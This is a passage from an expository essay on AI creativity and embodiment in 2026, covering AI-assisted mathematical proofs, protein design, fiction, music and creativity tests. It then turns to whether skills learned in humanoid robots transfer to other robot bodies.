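The model had generalized Erdős's grid, whose points mathematicians can treat as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. It moved through an endless series of increasingly complicated number systems of a similar kind, while limiting how far the points spread. The more natural approach is to pick one system and let the points spread ever further. Sawin explains that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system one picks, so there seems to be no reason to try others. Number theorists already had the tools to show that a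 series like the model's exists, but nobody had expected them to matter for this problem.

OpenAI's staff had given the model, which had no special training in mathematics, a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof and judged its importance in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). Timothy Gowers, who has won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. These views are compatible because the model used old tools in a way nobody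 had before, which in Boden's terms is combinational creativity of a very high order.

Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* binary digits to write and the rest of the work takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten digits allow 1,024 possibilities, and thirty allow about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the main hints would be to look for a counterexample, generalize the known grid, and try number systems of growing complexity. Gowers thinks this list is fairly short and that a famous earlier proof about distances between points would have needed a longer one. He calls this wild speculation, and he expects AI to solve harder problems soon.

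A second system gives his view some support. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of many AI agents that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and, over 15 rounds, reached the same central construction as OpenAI's model. The researchers already knew that a counterexample existed, which may have affected how they set up the problem, but more than one AI system was evidently able to find the idea.

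### The Jacobian conjecture

Suppose a formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn three numbers into three others, and never gives the same output for two inputs that are very close together. According to the Jacobian conjecture, it would never give the same output for two inputs that are far apart either, and another formula of the same kind would reverse it. Mathematicians had expected this to be true no matter how many numbers were involved.

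In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The formula sends three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone who knows school algebra can check by hand. A counterexample must also have a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, and checking this takes a short calculation. Within a day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed the result with a computer proof-checker, as they report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

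The formula is easy to check but would have been very hard to find by trial and error. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a blog post by the Fields medallist Terence Tao, explains that a formula of this size requires 1,329 separate quantities to cancel to zero. The formula is made up of three polynomials with at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, far too few to expect this by luck.

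Mathematicians have since worked out why the counterexample exists. A cubic expression with three factors can be split into one factor and the product of the other two in three ways, which correspond to the three inputs that share an output. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, and the conjecture remains open for formulas in two variables.

### OpenAI's 372 problems

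The two counterexamples do not appear to be isolated successes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt.

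Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke down the results four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported solutions to special cases of another 27%. The fully solved problems were about 6% of those it had tried. There were complete proofs for 42% in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal.

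Gowers suggested in May that AI might have an advantage in certain styles of problem, and the obvious candidate was searching for counterexamples. Five months later, only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so an advantage in finding them could no longer explain most of what AI was producing.

The work was also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

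OpenAI chose which problems to try and what to publish, but an independent test had already produced strong results. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao describes the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. Four AI systems, using models available to the public in late May, tried ten such problems, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the problems, at least one answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. Because a specialist had already solved each problem, the test shows professional skill rather than exceptional achievement.

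### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis which implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of the number one counts up to (a million, in this case). The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a function called the zeta function, apart from an easily listed set, lie on a single line.

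The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In September, two months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, about the equations of fluid flow, and so had already reached the milestone that the LEAP panel considered. Yet a week before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November, forecasters on Metaculus expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until about 2035.

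*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on repeated roots, such as the root 1 that occurs three times in the polynomial (*x* − 1)³. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them to whole numbers. Claude then suggested imitating repeated roots with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, which would have about a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

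Alpöge therefore supplied the question and the opening strategy, and Claude supplied at least one of the decisive ideas. He works for the company that makes Claude, so he has some reason to credit it generously, and nobody else can say exactly how the work was divided. Both also drew on other people's results. His timeline begins with a theorem that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends 41 days later.

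The proof's correctness does not depend on his account. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several different checking programs. These programs cannot determine whether the statement they verified is the one people care about, so experts had to compare the two (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Two organisations that look after Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof of Riemann's original hypothesis, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

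People do not yet understand the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

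This makes the proof's originality hard to judge. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between fields. Claude's chain of theta lifts may be one of these. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. But Go players could soon see what the move had achieved, while mathematicians have only begun to extract the ideas from this proof.

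### Solving problems and choosing them

Judged by the hard problems it has solved, AI has reached exceptional creativity in mathematics. Nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years of trying, and a person who solved it with the same amount of help would rank among the great mathematicians.

Tao considers building theories at least as important as solving problems, and he argues that a proof contributes fully only after others have understood it, simplified it and worked it into the textbooks. He calls this last stage the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up. Proofs written by current models also explain trivial steps at too much length and new ones too briefly.

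People also chose all the questions. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who examined the unit distance proof, observes that AI's best independent work has come from working through lists of problems, whereas mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions and formulating definitions too, but none of the 2026 results test this.

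### Discoveries in science

Testing scientific ideas usually requires experiments, which take longer than checking proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes one of the year's stronger cases. General-purpose models designed new proteins, and for each of five target molecules, some of the designs showed signs of attaching in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News. Specialized biology models helped produce the sequences and choose the candidates. Such models were already designing proteins, so this was mainly a case of general models catching up with them. The general models were also given a set task, to find a protein that attaches to a given target.

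*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence of inventiveness, but the problems were well defined, and a score showed whether each method had worked. Much outstanding science begins before the problem has been defined, when somebody notices that an odd result is worth investigating.

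### Fiction and poetry

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with the prize-winning Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 titles and wrote a short piece for all 60. Literary critics and scholars made 5,400 assessments of the pieces and rated GPT-4 far below Pron.

A test the following year had a more complicated result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Leading chatbots did the same from instructions and examples. The researchers also trained versions of ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. Expert readers, who had studied creative writing, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

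| Machine's passages | Odds ratio for similarity to the author's style | Odds ratio for quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbots, with instructions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT trained on the author's works | 8.16 | 1.87 |

An odds ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a higher ratio means they preferred the machine's writing. The experts strongly preferred human writing to that of the ordinary chatbots, but they preferred the specially trained model's writing to human writing, by a wide margin for style and a modest one for quality. The extra training and the writing together cost about $81 for a typical author.

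This result is impressive, but the test measured imitation. The human writers were skilled professionals in training, not the 50 famous authors whose styles they imitated. The test did not require anyone to develop a style worth copying, which was each author's first achievement. A passage of 450 words is also too short to test plot or character development. The result makes it plausible that a machine could produce a publishable page, but leaves open whether it could write a great novel.

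Ordinary readers are easier to please, which matters for any milestone based on sales. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) tested 1,634 people on poems by ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and on imitations by ChatGPT. Participants identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the machine's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked these poems partly because they were easier to understand, which a critic might well consider a flaw.

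Prizes offer little evidence so far. The Japanese novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize in 2024 and said that about 5% of her book came directly from ChatGPT. But she wrote the rest herself, and the story features an AI system.

### Music

Most listeners can no longer recognize machine-made music. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97% failed a blind test with two AI-generated songs and one by people. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, 12.5% should have passed by guessing at random. Only 3% did, so the AI-generated songs must have misled many listeners. But sounding human, the standard in the "musical Turing test" that Sandberg described in 1997, does not put a song on par with the best human work, because most songs by people are not outstanding either.

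In November 2025, a song credited to Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's US chart of country music downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with a few thousand sales. The top 40 milestone in the AI Impacts surveys would require a much larger audience.

Listening figures are a better guide to demand. Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of their plays were fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties. If that share still held, genuine plays of these tracks would make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

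Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so these figures underestimate how much people might otherwise listen to them. The figures also combine all uploads, including songs made in seconds. An average across 90,000 tracks a day cannot rule out a few excellent ones. A large blind test with composers and critics as judges would be much more informative.

### Creativity tests

Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many unusual ideas. In one test, people have a short time to think of unexpected uses for an everyday object. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, using objects such as a rope and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, mainly because many people gave poor answers, but the best human answers equalled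 or beat the chatbots'.

A much larger comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It used results from 100,000 people who had listed ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A program scores each list by how seldom its words appear in similar contexts. GPT-4 scored above the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model tested, and the top tenth were further ahead. The tested models are now old, so current ones may do better.

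Even a perfect score on a test of divergent thinking would be poor evidence of exceptional creativity. Among people, divergent thinking is only weakly related to creative achievement. Kim (2008) combined many studies and found a correlation of about 0.22, so test scores account for roughly 5% of the variation in achievement. The link could be weaker still for machines. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's score by increasing its "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random, but this change probably wouldn't make it better at writing novels.

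The tests also don't measure most of what produced the results in mathematics. Bloom attributes the unit distance disproof to patience and a vast knowledge of existing techniques. The model had to do three things that listing thirty uses for a brick doesn't require: keep working on an approach that experts thought unpromising, recognize when it was succeeding, and carry out a long argument without a mistake.

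### Epoch AI's test of research work

Models that can prove famous theorems still struggle with ordinary research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

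The faults are informative even though one organisation set the tasks, defined the standard and did the grading, and another employer might have been easier to satisfy. Reusing ideas does not necessarily prevent a discovery, since the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used known tools. Being unable to recognise better work is more serious, because a researcher who cannot tell a good idea from a mediocre one has no reason to abandon a first attempt. In mathematics, a proof-checker or a failed calculation can partly substitute for that judgement.

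### Why checkable fields moved first

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and a computer can recognize a correct solution. In 300 independent attempts, the model has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose the task is to write an outstanding story, and the only available judge is right 60% of the time. If 10 out of 1,000 stories are outstanding, the judge will accept 6 of those and 396 of the others, so only about 1.5% of the accepted stories will be outstanding, compared with 1% of all the stories. Producing more stories does not help much if nobody can find the good ones without much effort. Boden made a similar point about programs that breed images, which needed a person to choose the best.

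Checking also helps during training, because companies can reward a model for millions of correct answers without paying anyone to mark them. Rewarding good fiction requires readers, who are slow and often disagree. A model trained to please readers may learn to write accessible poems like those that ordinary readers preferred to Dickinson's.

Reliable checking lets people and machines build on mathematical work they have not read. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how proof-checkers allow researchers to divide a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and recombine them. Each verified result can also go into a shared library for later proofs, and the proof-checker Lean becomes easier and faster to use as its library grows, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Novelists cannot work this way, because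 approving each line separately does not produce a book.

Automatic checking is only part of the explanation. People checked the unit distance proof, and OpenAI describes the model behind it as general-purpose rather than built for mathematics. Mathematics also has ready-made lists of important problems, and nearly everything a mathematician needs to know is written down.

Some of the gap between fields may also exist because great work takes longer to recognize in some fields than in others. Mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, but critics took about seventy years to rank *Moby-Dick* among the great American novels. A machine could therefore write a great book well before anyone could tell that the forecast had come true.

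## Does building humanlike robots prepare for other bodies?

Alan Turing recommended mathematics as work for a thinking machine partly because it needs no body, and it is the field where AI has got furthest. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he considered two ways of making such a machine. Brooks recounts that the sure way was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside, finding things out for itself. Turing thought this too hard for the technology of his day, and he warned that it would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. He proposed starting with a brain that had almost no body and giving it games, languages, cryptography and mathematics to work on.

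Humanoid companies are now trying the first way. If they succeed, it is not obvious how much their work will help with a robot that rolls, flies, has four arms or is the size of a beetle. This affects how to read the forecasts, because the date for a capable humanoid might also be roughly right for capable machines of every other shape, or it might have very little bearing on them.

### The case for the human shape

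Stairs, door handles, shelves and power drills suit human bodies. A robot of the same shape could in principle use them without anyone having to rebuild a kitchen or factory around it. Brett Adcock of Figure describes the choice as building either millions of kinds of robot, each with its own job, or a single humanoid that does millions of jobs. A single design would also be cheaper to make, because its maker could spread the development costs over far more machines.

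The third argument concerns training. If Figure is right that humanoids can learn from ordinary video of people, billions of people are already producing training data for them, while nobody is producing any for a robot with four arms.

Investors have found the case persuasive. Brooks reports that when he sought money to build more of his company's wheeled warehouse robots, venture capitalists asked why he would bother, since everyone knew humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years.

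Rivière and Denain accept the argument about human spaces in the case of homes, but found that the human shape is rarely the best for industrial work. One likely reason is that a warehouse can keep a specialized robot busy for 20 hours a day, while a household might need a laundry-folding robot for half an hour and has no room for ten specialized machines. They also found that the best shape for outdoor work depends on the terrain.

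| Robot | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Proteus, on wheels | Moves loads of up to 400 kg around a warehouse | One floor, about 4 km/h |
| Four-legged robots | Cross rough ground, some at up to 15 km/h | Two hours on a battery at best |
| Elios 3, a collision-tolerant drone | Inspects boilers, mine shafts and caves | Films and scans but does not handle objects |
| Hydrus, a small submarine | Inspects underwater structures at depths of up to 300 m | Two hours on a battery, range of 1.5 km |
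| Loki's cleaner, with wheels and one arm | Carries a rubbish bag out of a building, using the lift | Cannot close the bag |

Wheeled robots can run for 10 to 20 hours, but they struggle on slopes and rough ground. The Loki robot needs a second hand to close the bag, so improving its software will not solve the problem.

There are exceptions in industry. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This job is hard for any robot because the cables twist and sag. Even so, the example supports using two arms at a workbench more than it supports using legs.

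The argument from human spaces also depends on those spaces staying as they are. Brooks points out that shippers have moved towards soft packages while warehouses have moved towards suction cups, which grip such packages more easily than any other kind of robot hand. Each change encouraged the other. If businesses keep adapting their goods to simple grippers, the advantage of a humanlike hand will shrink.

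Simple grippers have also proved more capable than some roboticists expected. When Benjie Holson set his household challenges for humanoids, he thought a robot would need to measure force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras and simple grippers, and Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such equipment could do.

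### The argument from embodiment

The main criticism comes from embodied cognition, the view that the body helps shape how a creature thinks and what it can learn. The Philosophers' Magazine traces the view's modern influence to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, but cautions that there is no unified theory of it.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein shows why the idea is attractive. They harnessed kittens in pairs so that one walked around and its movements carried the other in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walkers learned to avoid an apparent drop. To learn this, the kittens had to connect what they saw with their own movements.

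If skills develop in this way, a machine that learned in a humanlike body might have to start again in a different one, though the same research also contains evidence that some skills could carry over. When monkeys learn to pull in food with a rake, some neurons that respond to objects near the hand start to respond to objects near the rake. Their brains can treat a tool as part of the body. People also learn to operate excavators, and children keep their skills while their arms and legs grow.

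In a 2017 dispute about humanlike machines, Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building machines that learn and think like people* that AI should copy several features of human learning. A machine should build models of cause and effect instead of only recognizing patterns. It should start with some of an infant's grasp of objects and of other people's goals. It should also combine familiar parts into new ideas and get better at learning with experience.

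Almost nothing on this list depends on having arms and legs. An infant knows that objects are solid and continue to exist when out of sight, and a drone or a submarine could use the same knowledge. Lake and colleagues point out that physics works the same way when a task is new. It also works the same way when the body is new, so on their account much of what a humanlike machine knew would still be useful in a different body. They also call it perfectly reasonable to build AI without imitating people, and say their article has little bearing on such work.

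Several of the replies that the journal published from other researchers bear on bodies. The computer scientist Bruce MacLennan (2017) argued that animals acquire physical competence by interacting with their surroundings through their bodies, and social competence by interacting with others. This knowledge is implicit, like a cyclist's sense of balance, and allows more fluent behaviour than explicit rules do. He leaves understanding how animals acquire and use such implicit models as an open challenge. A robot's grasp of physics, if it took this form, would be hard to copy to another robot, because it might be tied to the weight and reach of the arm that learned it. This inference about robots goes beyond MacLennan's argument, which is about how animals acquire their skills.

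In *Social-motor experience and perception-action learning bring efficiency to machines* (2017), Marin and Mostafaoui argued that machines can learn as fast as people only by following the human loop of perception and action, in which a person acts on an object and the object's response prompts the next action. This supports imitating people more closely, but it also gives a reason to expect trouble with other bodies, since a machine that acts differently will get different responses.

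The anthropologist Daniel Moerman (2017), in *The argument for single-purpose robots*, rejected the goal of building humanlike robots. He thought it implausible that a robot would fall in love or prefer Scotch to bourbon, and saw no need for artificial people when the world already had seven billion real ones. He preferred machines that do one thing well, such as welding cars. He also suspected that a $100 drone with four propellers could do most of what robotic birds with flapping wings do. In that case, engineers got cheap flying robots by abandoning the animal's shape.

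None of these replies reports a test of whether a skill still works in a different body. Even in humans, psychologists disagree about how much thought depends on the body. Arthur Glenberg holds that concepts are necessarily grounded in sensing and moving, while Bradford Mahon argues that abstract thought does not depend on sensing and moving but only tends to evoke them. Robots allow a more direct test, because engineers can move the same software from one body to another and count how often it succeeds.

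### How one model controls different bodies

Two robots may have different numbers of joints, cameras in different places and no sensors in common. Engineers have several ways to control both with the same neural network:

- **Describe the hand's movement.** The network outputs seven numbers. Three say how far the hand should move in each direction, three say how it should turn, and one opens or closes the gripper. Each robot's own software then works out how to bend its joints.
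- **Leave blanks.** The network's list of outputs is long enough for the most complicated robot. Simpler robots ignore the entries they don't need, and the network skips any camera that a robot lacks.
- **Describe the body.** Along with the sensor readings, the network gets a short description of every joint, such as where it is and how far it can turn.
- **Work out the body from experience.** The network keeps track of its recent commands and what happened after each. If it tells a knee to bend and the knee stays still, it can adjust for a jammed motor without anyone reporting the fault.

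The choice of method limits what can transfer. The command "two centimetres left, then close" produces the same motion in an arm with six joints as in one with seven, but a drone can't use it. The last two methods can work with more varied bodies if the network has trained on enough of them.

### Experiments with several robots

Cross-embodiment transfer, using what was learned with one body to control another, became a large-scale project in 2023. Researchers from 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. They trained shared models on data from nine robot arms and compared them with models that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. In laboratories with little data, the smaller shared model succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratory's own model. It did not help laboratories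 that already had plenty of data, apparently because it was too small to learn from all the data, but a larger shared model outperformed the local models there too.

One test from that project measured how much one robot gains from another's data. The researchers asked a Google robot to use skills that were missing from its own training data but present in recordings of a different arm, the WidowX. A model trained without the pooled data succeeded 27% of the time, and one trained with it succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers removed the WidowX recordings and retrained the second model, its success rate fell to 43%, so the WidowX data had helped the Google robot considerably. But both robots were single arms with simple grippers, and the project did not test robots that were absent from the training data.

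Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, covers a wider range of bodies. The company trained one model for ALOHA 2, a pair of tabletop arms; a pair of larger Franka arms; and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. It reports that Apollo and the Franka arms could do tasks that only ALOHA 2 had practised, and that transfer also worked in the other direction. This is the closest evidence to a direct answer about humanoids, and it is encouraging because skills moved both to and from the human shape. But all three robots have two arms and work on objects in front of them, and the tasks required little of Apollo's lower body, where it differs most from the others.

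Legged robots are a harder test because they have to keep their balance. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Bo Ai and colleagues generated about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs and varied their proportions and joints. They trained controllers on random subsets of these robots and tested them on bodies left out of training. Performance on unfamiliar bodies rose with the number of bodies in training, and adding bodies helped far more than adding practice with the same ones. The best controller then enabled two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1, to walk without further training.

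A company that perfects one humanoid has only one body in its training set. Building ten thousand identical copies would add practice but not variety, and variety prepared the controllers for something new. This result suggests that a group that wants its software to work in many bodies should train it on many bodies, with no special reason to include a humanoid.

Skild AI, an American robotics company, has taken this idea further. It reports training a controller in simulation on 100,000 different bodies. Rivière and Denain describe how the controller, while running, adapts to jammed motors, broken or missing limbs, extra parts stuck to its legs and unexpected loads. They add that Gemini Robotics 1.5 kept working through physical disturbances that would have made a fixed program fail. Skild's videos are good evidence that such adaptation is possible, but without a count of failures they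 do not show how reliable it is. Recovering from damage is also easier than adapting to a completely different machine, because a robot that loses part of a leg keeps most of its old body.

### Learning from human hands

A person's body is, in effect, one more body that robots can transfer skills from. If humanoids were the only robots that could learn from human video, the argument about training data would strongly favour the human shape.

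In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer and colleagues, 2025), Physical Intelligence tested whether its robots could learn from video of people. The robots have arms with two-fingered grippers and do not look much like people. The researchers treated the human hand as another kind of robot hand, tracked its position in the video and trained the model on human and robot examples together. The human examples barely helped a model with little earlier training. When the model had already trained on many robots, places and tasks, they nearly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in the human data.

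The gain came from broad experience with robots, not from a humanlike body. Figure's trial in 30 homes showed that human video can greatly improve a humanoid, but Figure did not repeat the trial with a robot of another shape, so nobody knows how much of the improvement depended on the robot's resemblance to people. A humanoid may well learn more from each hour of video, particularly for tasks that need several fingers, but robots of other shapes can learn from it too.

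### Language models that start with no body

Turing's second approach, a brain without a body, has recently led back to robots. In several tests, Anthropic put general language models in control of machines that nobody had specifically trained them to operate. If embodiment matters as much as its strongest advocates believe, these models should be nearly helpless.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models from several companies on different bodies and at different levels of control. At the lowest level, the model set the force at every joint. At the highest, it gave simple commands to a controller that could already walk or grasp.

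| What the model decided | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint forces, directly or by writing a program | Simulated humanoid with 29 joints | No model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position |
| The same | Simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints | The best models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Each movement of the hand | Simulated arm in a kitchen | Completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts |
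| The same, with a cursor for measuring distances | The same arm, on ten of the tasks | The best model's success rose from 6% to 32% |
| Walking speed and direction | Simulated four-legged robot with a ready-made walking controller | The best model scored 54 out of 100 over eleven navigation tasks |

Even the weak results at the joint level overstate how well the models would control a real robot. A legged robot needs about 83 decisions a second, but the models take two and a half to five seconds to make one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the models computed each decision, which isn't possible with a real robot in motion.

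The humanoid was the hardest machine to control for a model that starts without a body. Four-legged robots were easier, and an arm bolted to a table did not have to balance at all. Humanoid companies have the opposite order in mind, with the human shape coming first and leading to everything else.

The models' worst failures at the higher levels were spatial. On a real four-legged robot, no model completed a loop of an office corridor. Some walked past a turning, and others carried on as if they had turned when they had not. One treated the way as clear despite a rubbish bin left of centre in its camera image, and dragged the bin along by one leg for a couple of metres. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door. A model with years of practice moving a body might have avoided these mistakes, as Held and Hein's walking kittens avoided the drop.

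A lack of bodily experience cannot be the whole problem, because every model tested scored higher on the navigation tasks when given the robot's heading in degrees. Part of the trouble was simply that the models lacked this information. The models also appear to be learning about space without bodies, since newer ones got more from camera images than from written descriptions of the same scene, while older ones did better with the descriptions.

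A drone's body is even less like a human's. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested 15 models on the five steps a drone needs to find and follow a particular person in an office, and compared them with software that people had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5 matched that software on four of the steps in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on average it did so on only three. When it controlled a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the software did. It failed at mapping the office from video, scoring about half as well as the software, and flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone moved slowly and the tests used only one office, so the results might be worse outdoors or in a crowd.

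The clearest comparison with people comes from a test with a robot dog. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of programming tasks that two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had attempted the previous August. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, Claude took under ten minutes, compared with three hours for the team that had help from an earlier Claude model and six hours for the team that didn't. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics, so the skill came with general improvements.

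But Claude could not write a program that made the dog bring back a beach ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball, then knocked the ball about without much control. The employees' own program had failed in the same way. But when they steered the dog with a handheld controller, they learned with some practice to nudge the ball back. They noticed each error, judged how it related to their last command and adjusted the next one. They had no experience of moving on four legs, and the dog's own software did the walking, so they relied on a skill from their human bodies, correcting mistakes as they happened. This is fair evidence for Marin and Mostafaoui's loop of perception and action, and also evidence that the loop can carry over to another body.

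### Which skills carry over

These experiments suggest that a skill transfers well when someone can describe it without mentioning the robot's body. Recognizing a dirty plate, understanding an instruction and planning the steps of a job in order are much the same for a humanoid and a wheeled arm. Robots got much of this knowledge from language models, which have no body, so it does not depend on building humanlike machines first.

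Hand movements transfer between bodies that have something like a hand, including from people to two-fingered grippers. The skills a humanoid learned by loading dishwashers would probably make a wheeled robot with similar arms much better at the job. They would help a robot with suction cups less, because it needs to find flat surfaces rather than the edges a hand would grip.

Balance and walking transfer between legged robots if the controller has been trained on many bodies. These results are not evidence that training on one humanoid would be enough. The details of force and grip are the least likely to transfer, because they depend on the weight of the arm, the softness of the fingertips and what the robot can feel. They are also the hardest to test, since few robots have a usable sense of touch.

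The physics of handling objects also changes for very small robots and flying ones. If a robot shrinks to a hundredth of its length, its weight falls by a factor of a million (100³) but its surface area by only ten thousand (100²). Surface forces, such as stickiness, therefore become about a hundred times stronger relative to weight. A tiny gripper may pick up a grain of sand easily and then be unable to release it. A drone that presses on a door pushes itself backwards because it has no feet on the ground. A humanoid's experience with cups and doors would be misleading in both cases, although its ability to recognize a door would still help.

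The date of a capable humanoid is therefore a fair guide to the date of capable two-armed robots on wheels, which might well come first because they do not have to balance. It is a poor guide to most other machines, since warehouse robots, inspection drones and submarines were already in commercial use while researchers were still training humanoids to fold towels.

### Humanoids that look less human

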